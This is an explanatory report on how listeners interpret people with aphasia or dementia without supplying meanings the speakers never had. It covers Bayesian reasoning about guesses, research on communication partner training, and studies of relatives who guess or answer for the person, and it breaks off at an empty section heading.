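# Inferring What People with Impaired Communication Mean Without Putting Words in Their Mouths

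## What goes wrong when impaired speech is interpreted

Strokes, head injuries and dementia often leave people able to speak but hard to understand. They may say a fragment, a wrong word, or a well-formed sentence that does not fit the situation, and someone else has to work out what they meant. The interpreter is usually a spouse, nurse or speech therapist, though software is increasingly used. Interpreters can dismiss an utterance that carried a real message, or they can supply a message the speaker never had, which is hard to spot because it looks just like one correctly recovered from the speaker's words.

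A person's *intent* is what they were trying to say or get done, as distinct from the words that came out. Only the speaker has direct access to it, and the speaker has trouble communicating.

### Aphasia and dementia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by damage to the brain's language areas, most often from a stroke. About a third of stroke survivors have it, and about 2 million people in the United States live with it, according to *Aphasia* (2024), a guide from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders. It can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing, in a mix that varies widely from person to person. People with aphasia typically have trouble finding words. They recognise a thing but cannot name it, or they say a different word instead. In a sample answer from the MSD Manuals' *Testing a Person With Aphasia*, someone looking at a picture of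 a barking dog makes several false starts on "dog", swears, then says "pet" and adds "makes noise".

Clinicians divide aphasia into nonfluent and fluent forms. In Broca's aphasia, the best-known nonfluent type, people speak in short, effortful phrases and drop small words, as in "Walk dog." In Wernicke's aphasia, the best-known fluent type, people speak in long, easy sentences with little recoverable meaning and some made-up words, as in the institute's example, which begins "You know that smoodle pinkered, and that I want to get him round". The division is rough, and *Behavioural and neural structure of fluent speech production deficits in aphasia* (2022) notes that it has been widely criticized, partly because several different impairments can disrupt fluency. People with Broca's aphasia usually know that their speech is going wrong, and they tend to understand others better than people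 with Wernicke's aphasia do. People with Wernicke's aphasia often do not notice their own errors and have trouble following what others say, so they are presumably less likely to catch a listener's wrong guess.

Aphasia often leaves intellect largely intact. *AI and Aphasia in the Digital Age* (2024), a review, states that aphasia does not affect intelligence, though cognitive impairments can occur alongside it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) describes two people with global aphasia, a severe form that affects both speaking and understanding. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and one could write the names of only 2 out of 60. Yet the researchers concluded that understanding an event without words does not require the brain's language network. A stroke that causes aphasia can also damage other abilities. Up to 80% of people with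 aphasia have further cognitive deficits in the first year, according to *Aphasia severity mediates the relationship between attention and sentence comprehension* (2026), and attention problems are among the most consequential. It is therefore sensible to start by assuming that someone with aphasia has an intact mind, while recognizing that the assumption may be wrong.

Dementia, a progressive decline in memory and thinking, disrupts conversation in more ways. Word-finding trouble can be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease, and in primary progressive aphasia language declines first. But memory and attention suffer too. For *A Million Miles From How They Used to be*, Stirling, Jones and Beeke (2025) ran focus groups with people with dementia, spouses and professionals. One participant with dementia described starting to answer a question and finding that "the world has moved on". *Auditory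 and Visual Cues for Topic Maintenance with Persons Who Exhibit Dementia* (2015) explains that in dementia of the Alzheimer's type, grammar and speech sounds stay relatively intact while meaning and the social use of language deteriorate. A person may therefore say a clear, grammatical sentence whose purpose is hard to work out. A common example is "I want to go home", sometimes said by someone who is already at home.

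### Losing the words, the thread or the intention

Interpreting is most straightforward when the speaker has lost only the words. In Stirling and colleagues' focus groups, one spouse described a partner who "knows what he wants to say but he hasn't got the words". He has a definite message and can in principle recognise it when somebody else says it.

Speakers can also lose the thread of what they are saying, a problem researchers study as poor coherence. *Going off the rails* (2020) separates global coherence (how well each utterance relates to the overall topic) from local coherence (how well neighbouring utterances connect). Poor coherence is characteristic of Alzheimer's disease but also occurs after strokes, so it does not clearly distinguish the two conditions. The speaker did have a message, but may have lost track of it by the time a listener offers a guess. A yes is then weak evidence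 that the guess is right, particularly from someone prone to acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes regardless of the question.

Sometimes a person may have no settled intention. "I want to go home" can be audible without making clear what the person wants. *'I want to go home'* (2025), advice from the British charity Alzheimer's Society, says "home" may mean a former house, an earlier time of life, a sense of security, or a place that may not physically exist. Some people could say which they mean if asked. Others may be restless or frightened without having formed a particular request, and an interpreter who reports a definite message has then made it up, even if they meant well. Carers have even less evidence in advanced dementia, where they must use gaze, sounds and body movement to tell anxiety from pain, as *Interaction as care in advanced dementia* (2026) points out.

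### Hearing too little and hearing too much

*Under-interpretation* means treating an utterance as meaningless or unusable when a listener could have recovered its meaning. Nwolise, McKelvie and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital at Home for older residents with physical deterioration*, interviewed care home staff in the south of England. One manager described residents with aphasia who keep saying that they need to go to the train station when they mean that they need the loo. The care home staff understand this, but hospital staff, who in the manager's words "have no idea who this person is", do not. A nurse who puts the remark down to confusion leaves the patient in discomfort, and then probably in a wet bed, even though the patient repeatedly asked for the loo.

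*Over-interpretation* means attributing to a person a message that their words or signals do not support. The Alzheimer Society of Manitoba's *When a person living with dementia says "I want to go home"* (2025) tells carers that the request is often like saying "I am scared", "I am uncomfortable" or "I need something". It recommends comfort and distraction, with replies such as "OK we will go soon". That reading may well be right much of the time. But suppose a woman says it because she has thought about the care home and does not want to live there. Staff who follow the advice soothe her, ask what she will do first when she gets home, and change the subject. Nobody takes up her request, and nobody could tell from the exchange that she had made one. Separate advice from the Alzheimer's Society also suggests diverting the conversation, but it asks carers to find out where "home" is for this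 person and to log when the request comes, which could give them evidence that their interpretation is wrong.

The nurse on the ward may ring the care home because she knows she has not understood, but the carer who has decided that "home" means "I am scared" has no similar reason to check. Listeners should still guess, because otherwise the hospital patient will go on asking for trains without being understood.

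The 1997 edition of NIDCD's *Aphasia* contains a small case of over-interpretation. It translates the "smoodle" sentence as meaning that the dog needs to go out, so the speaker will take him for a walk, but the sentence never mentions a dog. The current edition omits the translation. It also omits a point worth keeping, that "Walk dog" is ambiguous. Depending on the situation, it can mean that the speaker will walk the dog, that somebody else should, or that the dog has wandered out of the yard.

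### Why a weak signal invites a strong guess

Those three meanings are enough to show how the error arises. A listener can use their *prior expectation*, which is how likely they thought each meaning was before hearing the person, and the fit of the words, which statisticians call likelihood. Likelihood is how probable it is that the person would have produced that utterance if they did mean this. For each possible meaning, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior expectation by the likelihood, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

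Suppose a man with aphasia walks the dog most afternoons. Before he speaks, his wife thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he will mean "I'll walk the dog" (A), a 0.2 chance of "You walk the dog" (B) and a 0.1 chance of "The dog has got out" (C), to use invented numbers. He might then say something clear, which would be very odd unless he meant C, or something degraded, which fits C only twice as well as it fits A or B.

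| Meaning | Prior expectation | Likelihood, clear utterance | Result | Likelihood, degraded utterance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: I'll walk the dog | 0.7 | 0.01 | 7% | 0.2 | 64% |
| B: You walk the dog | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| C: The dog has got out | 0.1 | 0.9 | 91% | 0.4 | 18% |

With the clear utterance, C scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 out of a total of 0.099, or about 91%, although his wife had thought it the least likely message. With the degraded utterance, A scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 out of a total of 0.22, or 64%, while C scores 0.04, or 18%. She therefore concludes that he is going for a walk, even though his words favoured C two to one. If he had produced pure noise, equally probable under all three meanings, her estimate for A would have stayed at 70%.

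Choosing A is reasonable, because it is the best single guess if her expectations are accurate. But she is likely to miss unexpected messages, and those are often the ones a person most needs to get across. To overturn a seven-to-one expectation, the evidence must favour C by more than seven to one. If each of his utterances favours C by only two to one, she will choose A every time she decides after just one. He has a chance if she keeps him talking, because three independent hints of that strength (a gesture towards the gate, say) multiply to eight to one, which puts C slightly ahead of A, by 47% to 41%.

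Ordinary listeners seem to behave roughly this way. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran, 2025) reviews experiments in which healthy adults read sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Many readers took the daughter to have received the candle, as if a "to" were missing. They did this more often when the surrounding text contained more errors, and listeners relied more on plausibility when the speaker had a foreign accent. Knowing that a speaker has aphasia ought to have a similar effect, though those experiments did not test it.

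The closest measurement of how much listeners supply when speech is unclear comes from research on young children. *How Adults Understand What Young Children Say* (Meylan, Foushee and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of children aged one to four to test how well computer models could predict which word an adult transcriber would write down. A model that used the surrounding conversation but not the sounds of the word matched the transcriber 60% of the time, one that used the sounds but no expectations about what children say matched 42%, and one that used both matched 90%. Expectations also mattered more as pronunciation got worse. When a child's version of a word was two sounds away from the adult form, the combined model gave the transcriber's choice about 64 times the probability that the sounds-only model did. At six sounds away, it gave 5,928 times the probability.

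The 90% measures agreement with what adults wrote down, since no one could ask the toddlers what they had meant. Meylan and colleagues allow that a child may have had no adult word in mind. There is also reason to expect worse results with adults who have lost language, because they still have a much wider range of things to say than toddlers do. Strong expectations work well for toddlers because toddlers talk about few things, and the researchers note that such expectations help less as the range of messages grows.

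These errors matter more because interpreters apparently mostly can't tell when they are guessing. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau, Geipel and colleagues, 2022), Americans who knew no Chinese heard Mandarin speakers say ambiguous phrases and picked the intended meaning from four options. They were given each phrase in English, so they only had to judge what the speaker meant by it. They were right 35% of the time, against 25% by chance, but believed they were right 65% of the time. Their confidence barely tracked their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.15. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) found that partial familiarity with a language widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. Italians hearing Spanish were right 40% of the time and believed they were right 80% of the time, compared with 26% and 54% for Italians hearing a Chinese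 dialect.

These speakers had no impairment, and the listeners could not ask them questions, as a wife at home can. The analogy to aphasia is still worrying. Someone who hears "walk dog" is more like an Italian hearing Spanish than one hearing Chinese, because both words are familiar and give a strong feeling of having understood.

So the weaker the signal, the more the answer reflects the interpreter, and fluent output hides this. When the wife tells a neighbour "He says he's taking the dog out", the neighbour doesn't learn that this reading was only 64% likely, or that most of that figure came from her rather than from his speech. Software can also read in too much. In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026) had language models mark which words in sixteen picture descriptions conveyed correct information,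 a standard measure in aphasia assessment. The workable models found most of the words they should have, but systematically credited too many others. Scoring words is simpler than interpreting a person, but the models still erred towards finding meaning that wasn't there.

This section covers eight cases: trained conversation partners, relatives who guess, interviews with people with dementia, facilitated communication (in which a helper physically supports a person's typing or pointing), brain-signal decoders, speech recognition, AI tools that draft a user's sentences, and general-purpose assistants. For each, we ask where the content of the message came from, how anyone checked the interpretation, and whether that check could have exposed an error. A message-passing test can expose one because it gives information to the person but not to the helper.

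## Training conversation partners for people with aphasia

The wife who concludes that her husband is about to walk the dog could say so to him and see whether he objects. Speech therapists teach relatives, volunteers and hospital staff to check their guesses this way, along with other ways of making conversation easier. This is called communication partner training. The best-known version is Supported Conversation for Adults with Aphasia (SCA), which the speech therapist Aura Kagan developed at the Aphasia Institute in Toronto. SCA trains the *conversation partner*, the person talking with someone whose communication is impaired, and does not try to repair anyone's language. *Creating opportunities to communicate and connect in a global pandemic* (2025) reports Kagan's reasoning that a conversation depends on the skill and experience of both people and on the materials available to them.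 Training the partner therefore matters as much as training the person with aphasia.

### Acknowledging competence

SCA asks the partner to acknowledge that the person with aphasia is a competent adult, and to help them reveal that competence. Partners acknowledge it mostly through their manner. The Aphasia Institute's *Communication Tools* recommends using a natural tone of voice, discussing adult topics, and saying "I know that you know" at suitable moments. Partners should also take the blame when a conversation breaks down, for instance by saying that they are not good at explaining things. In *Interview with Aura Kagan, Ph.D* (2003), Kagan says that conversation should be "simple, but not simplistic". Her institute has drawn hundreds of pictographs to support conversation, grouped by topics that friends and families talk about rather than by nouns and verbs.

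This attitude protects people from under-interpretation. A nurse who assumes that the patient asking for the train station has something to say will keep trying to find out what it is. But the Aphasia Institute's *Tips for Communicating with a Person with Aphasia* (2011) puts the assumption very strongly, telling partners to acknowledge that the person "knows what they want to say but cannot say it". A partner who assumes this is true of everyone, including people whose stroke also damaged attention or memory, may start finding messages that aren't there.

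Hinckley and Jayes (2023), in *Person-centered care for people with aphasia*, write that staff who underestimate a patient's ability to decide may shut them out of decisions about their own treatment, and that overestimating it may lead staff to withhold help the patient needs, leaving the patient to make a decision without understanding it.

### Getting the message in, getting it out, and verifying

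Revealing competence takes three steps. The partner gets their own message in, helps the person get a message out, and then verifies it.

Getting the message in means using short sentences, one idea at a time, with gestures, pictures and key words written in thick black marker. In the tip sheet's example, a carer says in one sentence that she will help the person get up, shower and dress and then go to breakfast, but that the pill comes first. She should instead say "Here is your pill to take", hand it over, pause, and then mention the shower. This step also affects interpretation, because an answer is hard to interpret if the person did not understand the question.

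To help the person get a message out, the partner settles the general topic before the details, asks one thing at a time, allows plenty of time, and invites the person to point, draw, gesture or write. The tip sheet recommends multiple choice over yes/no questions when the partner can list likely answers. PrAACtical AAC's *Aphasia, Supported Communication, Written Choice Strategy, + Variations* (2013), a guide for therapists, is stricter, allowing only one or two yes/no questions in this kind of exchange. Multiple choice is preferable because someone who tends to say yes to everything will seem to answer a yes/no question, but has to choose when given a list of four words.

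To verify, the partner sums up what they think the person meant and asks whether it is right. In this report's terms, the summary is a *candidate interpretation*, a guess the person can accept or reject, and the person's own answer is the *confirmation*.

### A worked exchange

The tip sheet gives the start of a conversation about music, which we can continue with an invented volunteer, Ruth, and an invented man with aphasia, Tom. Ruth says she has heard that Tom is a big music fan and asks what kind he likes. He does not answer, so she writes OPERA, CLASSICAL, BLUES and OTHER on paper, reads the words aloud and waits. Tom points to OTHER. She writes a second list: JAZZ, FOLK, COUNTRY and SOMETHING ELSE. He taps JAZZ and moves his fingers as if on a keyboard.

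Ruth adds PIANO to the page and says slowly, "So let me make sure I understand. You like listening to jazz piano." She puts down a card with YES on one half and NO on the other. Tom points to NO, and then to himself. Ruth writes LISTEN and PLAY. He points to PLAY. When she sums up again, he points to YES.

Ruth's first list left out Tom's kind of music, and her summary said that he listens to the piano, when in fact he plays it. The summary was a sensible reading of everything he had done so far, and without the card she would probably have gone home believing it. Ruth wrote most of the words, but *authorship* depends on whose knowledge and choices determined the content, and by that standard the message was Tom's. She did not know that he played, so she could hardly have steered him towards saying so.

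Partners can easily forget to offer a choice that means "none of these". In Garrett's (2006) *Written Choice Conversation Strategy*, a one-page guide for nurses, a nurse asks a patient called Gus what he wants to watch on television and writes "Sports", "News", "Cops" and "Nothing". Gus points to "Cops", and she circles it and tells him she will turn it on. If Gus had wanted a film, he could not have said so, because "Nothing" would presumably have left the television off. Confirming his answer aloud gives him a chance to protest, but the nurse does not ask whether she has it right. PrAACtical AAC suggests a standard choice meaning that none of the options fits and the partner should offer others. It adds that this does not happen often, though a partner who never offers that choice cannot know how often it does.

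The *Communication Tools* page also lists "expanding on what you think the person might be trying to say" as a way to verify. This needs care because it adds to what the person has expressed. Suppose Ruth had said, "You play jazz piano, and you've missed it since your stroke." Tom might point to YES only because the first half is true. If she asks about each addition separately, he can reject one without rejecting the rest.

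### What a yes is worth

Verification can expose an error only if the person would reject a wrong summary. In the example of the wife and the dog, she was 64% sure that her husband meant to take the dog out. Suppose he says yes to a correct summary 95% of the time.

| How often he says yes to a wrong summary | Her confidence after he says yes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 60% | 74% |
| As often as to a correct one | 64% |

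In the last row, she gets an answer but learns nothing from it. This can happen when the person with aphasia agrees by default or doesn't understand the summary. Hinckley and Jayes describe a fictional stroke patient, Terry, who answers "Okay, okay" to the neurologist, the nurse and the therapists. The physical therapist thinks Terry understands them, but the nurse is not so sure. They can't tell who is right because none of them has asked a question to which "okay" would be the wrong answer.

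Hinckley and Jayes advise staff to verify comprehension in two different ways when accuracy matters. Ruth could check her summary a second way by asking a little later whether Tom only listens to jazz. If he says yes to that too, she should trust neither answer and go back to pointing, drawing or a new list. Using a different method is also better than repeating the question, since whatever caused a mistaken yes the first time may well cause it again.

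### The 2001 trial

The main experimental test of SCA is a controlled trial that Kagan, Black and colleagues reported in *Training Volunteers as Conversation Partners* (2001). Twenty volunteers at the aphasia centre took SCA training, while 20 others only spent time with people with aphasia, so the comparison separates the effect of the training from that of getting used to aphasia. The trial grew out of Kagan's doctoral research, and she describes it as randomised in her 2003 interview.

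Raters scored the volunteers on how well they acknowledged and revealed their partners' competence. They also scored the people with aphasia, who had no training, on their social skills and how well they exchanged messages. The abstract reports each result as an F value, which compares the difference between groups with the spread of scores within them. If training made no difference, F would usually be around 1. The last column, calculated from the F values, shows roughly how much of the variation in scores was associated with training, leaving out variation the analysis attributed to other factors.

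| Who received the rating | Skill | F (1, 36) | p | Variation linked to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Acknowledging competence | 19.1 | < .001 | 35% |
| Volunteers | Revealing competence | 159.0 | < .001 | 82% |
| People with aphasia | Social skills | 5.7 | < .023 | 14% |
| People with aphasia | Message exchange | 17.6 | < .001 | 33% |

An F of 159 is very large for a study of 40 volunteers, and part of the reason must be that the ratings covered what the course taught. In the interview, Kagan says the researchers looked at whether volunteers made their own message clear, used techniques to help the other person respond, and knew how to check that they had understood. Volunteers who had just practised these skills ought to do well on them. Still, the result shows that the training taught the skills, which exposure alone evidently did not.

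The people with aphasia also scored higher, although only their partners were trained, so their language presumably did not improve. The obvious explanation is Kagan's, that they had abilities an unskilled partner had been hiding. But a skilled partner who offers sensible choices, sums up fluently and keeps the conversation moving may also make the person with aphasia look like a better communicator, whether or not the summaries are right. A rating of message exchange does not by itself show whether the partner revealed the person's competence or supplied it.

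In a smaller study, Kahn's (2002) master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Training 6th year medical students in the use of supportive communication strategies*, compared students who learned SCA-based techniques with students who heard a theory lecture. The trained students became significantly better at verifying what patients with aphasia told them when they took a medical history. Kahn's results do not establish how many errors the checking caught.

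### The wider evidence

Simmons-Mackie, Raymer and colleagues (2010), in *Communication Partner Training in Aphasia*, reviewed 31 studies of SCA and other programmes and graded the evidence using the American Academy of Neurology's system. They concluded that training is effective in improving the partner's communication or participation. For people with chronic aphasia, it is "probably effective", and only when they are talking with a trained partner. The reviewers found too little evidence to recommend training for people with aphasia in the acute stage, soon after a stroke, or to say whether training changes the language impairment itself, psychological adjustment or quality of life.

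A 2016 update added 25 articles and did not change those recommendations. All 25 reported positive changes, as had all 31 studies in the earlier review. Such uniform results are a little suspicious, because even if each study had a 95% chance of finding something positive, all 56 would do so only about 6% of the time. Researchers who measure several outcomes will often find one that improves, and disappointing pilot studies may never be published. The results suggest that training does some good, but they are a poor guide to how much.

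It is also hard to tell which part of the training helps. *'Better Conversations With Developmental Language Disorder'* (2026) summarises a follow-up of the same studies, which found that most described their training in too little detail for anyone to repeat it and rarely named the key ingredients. Verification might account for most of the gains, or they might come mainly from giving people more time to answer.

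Volkmer, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Better Conversations Communication Partner Training for Progressive and Non‐Progressive Aphasia*, state that there is still no research evidence on the best intensity or dose of training. *Improving communication partner training of familiar partners of people with aphasia* (2025) reports a pilot trial of a package to help speech pathologists train families and friends, because practice varies considerably. Training has also been extended to new groups, including people with primary progressive aphasia. *Influence of Speech and Language Therapy on Quality of Life* (2025) describes a pilot trial in which 18 people with this condition and their partners were randomly assigned to either four one-hour training sessions or no speech therapy. Scores for the burden of the disease showed a positive trend only in the trained group. A trial of 18 pairs could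 hardly be expected to show more than a trend, and the scores reflect how people felt about living with the disease rather than whether their partners understood them.

Hinckley and Jayes report that health services have introduced SCA at multiple sites in Denmark, and in Austria, Egypt, Greece, India and Serbia. Introducing it before there are better trials seems reasonable, since it is cheap and has no obvious way of doing much harm, provided staff don't take a certificate in supported conversation as proof that they have understood a particular patient.

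### Testing whether the partner understood

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what the person was trying to say. Carragher, Sage and Conroy, in *A novel treatment targeting the exchange of new information within storytelling*, explain that this is difficult in ordinary conversation because there is no outside standard of success and the speaker's intended word or meaning may be unclear. The partner may also misunderstand what the speaker expresses, and couples draw on shared knowledge that neither puts into words.

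They solved this by supplying the message. They recruited four people with chronic non-fluent aphasia and their spouses. The person with aphasia watched a clip of *Mr Bean*, a comedy with very little speech, while the spouse was out of the room. The spouse then came back, tried to find out what had happened in the clip, and reported the story to a researcher. Couples could use any method they liked, including guessing. This is essentially a message-passing test, and anyone could compare the spouse's report with the clip.

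Each couple then had six weekly sessions of about an hour and a half. The person with aphasia practised organising a story, and the spouse practised repairing misunderstandings. When the researchers tested them again with new clips, three of the four spouses understood more and one understood less. If training did nothing and each spouse was as likely to improve as to get worse, at least three of the four would improve nearly a third of the time. In two couples, the researchers saw consistent signs of a direct effect on both simple and complex stories.

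Hopper, Holland and Rewega (2002), in *Conversational coaching*, used a similar test with two couples in which the husband had aphasia. Each husband watched a videotaped story about a real event and tried to tell it to his wife. In the treatment sessions, a clinician coached both spouses. Afterwards, both couples communicated significantly more of the story's main concepts. Outside judges also understood more of the conversations, although the data were variable.

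These two studies come closest to showing that training makes partners more accurate, but together they cover six couples, with no untrained couples for comparison. Both trained the person with aphasia as well as the spouse, so neither isolates the effect of training the spouse. Neither study tested SCA volunteers, who would have less shared history with the person and might gain more from technique, or might guess less accurately to begin with.

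Hopper and colleagues counted the main concepts successfully communicated. This score can miss over-interpretation, because a wife who grasps six points and invents three does as well as one who grasps six and invents none. Carragher and colleagues used clips of Mr Bean, partly because he is familiar and real couples also have shared knowledge to work with. They used new clips each time and did not tell the spouses the subject in advance, but a spouse who knows the character can still predict that he will embarrass himself. A stricter test would include stories with unlikely endings and count the events that the partner made up.

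Researchers could easily add this to a trial like Kagan's. People with aphasia would watch a clip, then talk about it with either a trained or an untrained volunteer. The volunteer would then write down the story. If training works as its developers believe, trained volunteers should report more of the clip's events than untrained ones, without adding more events that weren't in it.

### Participation as a goal in itself

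Kagan and others who favour a social approach to aphasia can reply that such a test doesn't measure what most conversation is for, since people rarely talk to convey a plot. According to *Aphasia partnership training* (2025), conversations for people with aphasia are often shorter and less frequent than before the aphasia and can feel strange or cold, and couples may avoid certain topics. On the social view, somebody who spends an hour in adult company has gained something even if the volunteer misses a few details.

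In an international study cited by Cruice, Woolf and colleagues (2020) in *Preliminary outcomes from a pilot study of personalised online supported conversation*, people with aphasia ranked better communication first and participating more in life second among the results they wanted from rehabilitation. Cruice and colleagues offered 16 hours of supported conversation over Skype, with goals for each person's social life. The 27 people who finished reported more social contacts, more participation and a better quality of life, and still did eight weeks later. Their confidence in communicating rose and then slipped back, and their mood did not change significantly. The study had no control group, so the extra attention, or learning to use Skype, could account for some of the gains.

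The reply justifies measuring participation, and it makes Kagan's results valuable even if they provide little evidence about accuracy. But people with aphasia also asked for meaningful conversations, and it is hard to see how a conversation stays meaningful for long if the other person keeps misunderstanding. Tom might enjoy an afternoon with a volunteer who thinks he only listens to jazz, but still be sorry that she never asked him to play.

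Hinckley and Jayes describe an invented hospital patient, Mary, who has aphasia and a broken hip. Her doctors need her decision about surgery. She struggles to follow their explanation and seems to want to say something about it, and some of them think they should ask her son instead. Supported conversation would help her take part in the discussion, but the doctors would still have to find out whether she understood the risks and whether she was trying to say yes, say no, or ask about the anaesthetic.

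## Relatives who guess and relatives who speak for the person

Most families who live with aphasia never take a course in supported conversation, so they work out their own way of guessing. Goodwin (1995), in *Co-Constructing Meaning in Conversations With an Aphasic Man*, filmed one such family at home. The man had been a successful New York lawyer until a stroke paralysed his right side and took almost all of his speech. Goodwin calls him Rob in this paper and Chil, the better-known name, in later ones. After months of therapy he could say "yes", "no" and "and", and thirteen years later those were still his only words.

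He had kept many other abilities. *Pointing and the Collaborative Construction of Meaning in Aphasia* (2000) describes his comprehension as excellent though not perfect, and mentions that he rode his electric scooter to Starbucks alone and had long phone conversations with his children. He could gesture with his left hand and say the same word with very different intonations. *Producing Sense with Nonsense Syllables* (Goodwin, Goodwin and Olsher, 2002) draws on more than 200 hours of video of him at home.

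### Ordering breakfast with yes and no

One morning in 1992, Chil's nurse asks what he wants for breakfast while his wife stands nearby. The nurse has been away for six months and this is her second day back. She suggests toast. He says yes, but with the falling and rising tone people use partway through a list, then adds "uh no" and rocks his hand from side to side. The nurse takes this to mean that she hasn't finished guessing, and suggests cheese. He says "No no." She suggests butter, and he says no. He says no again while she is still hesitating over her next suggestion.

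His wife tries "Just jelly?" After a second he gives a short, soft no and looks past both women, his face and body showing frustration. The nurse heads for the refrigerator to show him what is in it. Talking over her, his wife says "English muffin?" He jerks his head back towards her and says yes, which Goodwin hears as partly a request to repeat it. She asks in a full sentence whether he wants an English muffin, and this time his yes is louder and longer, and rises steeply in pitch. The nurse holds up the packet and asks once more, and after more than three seconds he says yes again. For the topping, he turns down jelly and then accepts butter.

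Goodwin thinks toast was nearly right. Chil's mixed answer kept the search open, whereas a flat yes would have got him toast and a flat no might have led the women to suggest cereal or eggs. But the nurse began asking about toppings for toast before he had settled on the bread, so each no sounded like a refusal of one topping. Goodwin thinks Chil was objecting to the whole line of questions, and his best evidence is that Chil refused butter and then accepted it about half a minute later. That is persuasive, although a man might want butter on a muffin and not on toast. Goodwin also warns that the rocking hand is easy to interpret with hindsight, and that he has too few examples to establish what "No no" usually means.

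Whatever those refusals meant, Chil chose the order himself, though he never said "English muffin". The women clearly did not know what he wanted, since they had to go through toast, cheese, butter and jelly to find out. Each suggestion was a guess at what he meant, and he rejected the wrong ones. He does not seem like someone who agrees to everything, because he turned down jelly both times it came up. He confirmed the muffin when he heard it named and again when the nurse showed him the packet.

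One part of the order, however, comes from his wife. As the nurse moves on to the topping, she says "Just one", presumably meaning one muffin. She very likely knows her husband's appetite, but nobody asks him.

### Hints, guesses and dead ends

Chil's family sometimes called these exchanges "Twenty Questions", and the arithmetic of that game shows why some searches take so long. A yes or no can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one item from about a million. If 64 messages are equally likely, halving finds the right one in 6 questions, while guessing one at a time takes about 32 on average. Families do better than that because they start with the likely guesses. But repeated guesses in the wrong category rule out very little. Asking "Is it something to put on the toast?" would have let Chil rule out all the toppings with a single no.

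Researchers call these exchanges "hint and guess" sequences. Laakso and Klippi (1999), in *A closer look at the “hint and guess” sequences in aphasic conversation*, analysed them among both fluent and non-fluent speakers. They found a regular structure of four phases, much the same whatever the type of aphasia. Other people can see and join the search for a word, which psychologists had mostly studied as a process inside one person's head.

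Relatives and therapists join in differently when a person with aphasia is searching for a word. Laakso's *Collaborative participation in aphasic word searching* compared ten Finnish conversations at home with ten at the start of therapy sessions. At home, a man called Reino says that something "went off", gets stuck on "that", and points at a mobile phone on the table. His daughter says "telephone". He agrees and adds that the battery is dead. In the clinic, a woman called Niina is trying to name what grows in her garden. She looks at her therapist, who stays silent, so she looks away, tries several more fragments and finally sighs.

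Relatives quickly supplied a word when the person looked or pointed at them. Therapists asked questions, offered fuller summaries or handed the turn back. Laakso concludes that the relatives' approach seems more effective and that therapists could use it too. It does help the conversation move forward, and Reino's next sentence is decent evidence that his daughter had the right word. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the therapists, who may have wanted Niina to practise finding the word and did not have decades of shared family life to help them guess it.

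The word that ends the search may be the wrong one, particularly if the speaker is tired of searching. One woman in Laakso's study, explaining a group she belongs to, says "Bible", begins a word with "pi-" and then says "history", while pointing at her husband. He says it is a Bible study group. The Finnish word for this kind of group is *piiri*, so "pi-" supports his guess. If she had said only "Bible history", his answer would have depended much more on what he already knew about her week.

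Laakso also writes that speakers who look at or point to a listener are usually inviting a guess, while those who look away or raise a palm usually want to keep trying. Chil looked away after refusing cheese, but the nurse, who had only a second or so to decide, suggested butter anyway.

Guessing is hardest when nothing in the room suggests the topic. When Chil made a sound and pointed as the nurse was pulling up his sock, "Up more?" was an easy guess. Goodwin says that introducing something absent was one of Chil's major difficulties. During one phone call with his son, the family couldn't work out what Chil was trying to say, and the nurse called back that evening to say they had worked it out after several hours. Another time, Chil led his son to the car, had him drive to a mall, and took him from shop to shop looking for an example of what he meant.

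Those searches succeeded because his family assumed that he meant something. Soon after the stroke, Chil kept pointing and objecting aloud while doctors fitted a catheter, and they took this for the ravings of a brain-damaged man. Three days later they discovered that they had inserted it wrongly and that he had been in pain the whole time. He could only make sounds and point, but pain would have been a fairly obvious first guess.

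### Answering in the person's place

Aphasia researchers use "speaking for" to mean answering a question addressed to someone else. A relative who does this skips the step in which the person could say no. For example, an interviewer asks a man with aphasia how he spends his mornings, his wife says that he reads the paper, and the interviewer writes it down. The man may nod, but he may have been about to say that he can't read any more.

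In early interviews, people with aphasia said it frustrated them when others spoke for them, and relatives said they tried not to. When Croteau's group filmed couples, some spouses often spoke for their partners. For *Overprotection in conversation in couples with aphasia*, Croteau and Le Dorze (2005) later gave 18 couples questionnaires about overprotection and then filmed them in an interview. They found moderate relationships among overprotection, speaking for the partner, and how much the person with aphasia took part. Protective spouses may silence their partners, but severe aphasia could also produce this pattern by making spouses more protective and more inclined to answer, while limiting how much the person with aphasia says.

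How the person responds immediately afterwards is more informative. When researchers observed eight couples in interviews, the person with aphasia usually approved of what the spouse had added and continued to participate fully. But after unsolicited answers, people with aphasia sometimes participated less. This fits what Laakso saw at home. A wife who supplies a word after her husband has turned to look at her is helping him finish his own sentence, but if she answers before he has tried, she takes away his chance to answer for himself.

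But approval is weaker evidence than it sounds. Once the wife has said that he reads the paper, he has to interrupt her, find the words to correct her and contradict her in front of a stranger if he disagrees. Many people without aphasia would say nothing. Chil's relatives asked with a rising tone and waited, sometimes for several seconds, which made "no" as easy to say as "yes".

Martinelli, in a dissertation on aphasic conversation as joint work, argues that health professionals should reconsider their view of speaking for someone with aphasia, since it can give the person better access to communication. Part of the research concerned people who had lived with aphasia for ten years or more, and the argument is persuasive for them. Long-married couples have often divided up the talking for decades, and a husband who has always let his wife tell the holiday story may not want a therapist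 to stop her. Goodwin describes Chil prompting his wife to recall an event they had shared, so that she could tell it to other people while he commented through his intonation. He had chosen the story and could object to how she told it.

Such habits can also be hard for relatives to judge in themselves. A researcher interviewed all six members of a family in which the mother had a progressive aphasia that makes speech slow and effortful, and analysed three months of conversations that the family recorded themselves. The father's speaking for her was a major theme with him and with all four adult children. The help a person needs keeps changing as a progressive condition advances, and a husband who rightly begins answering a few questions for his wife may find a year later that he is answering nearly all of them without having decided to.

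### How well relatives predict what someone wants

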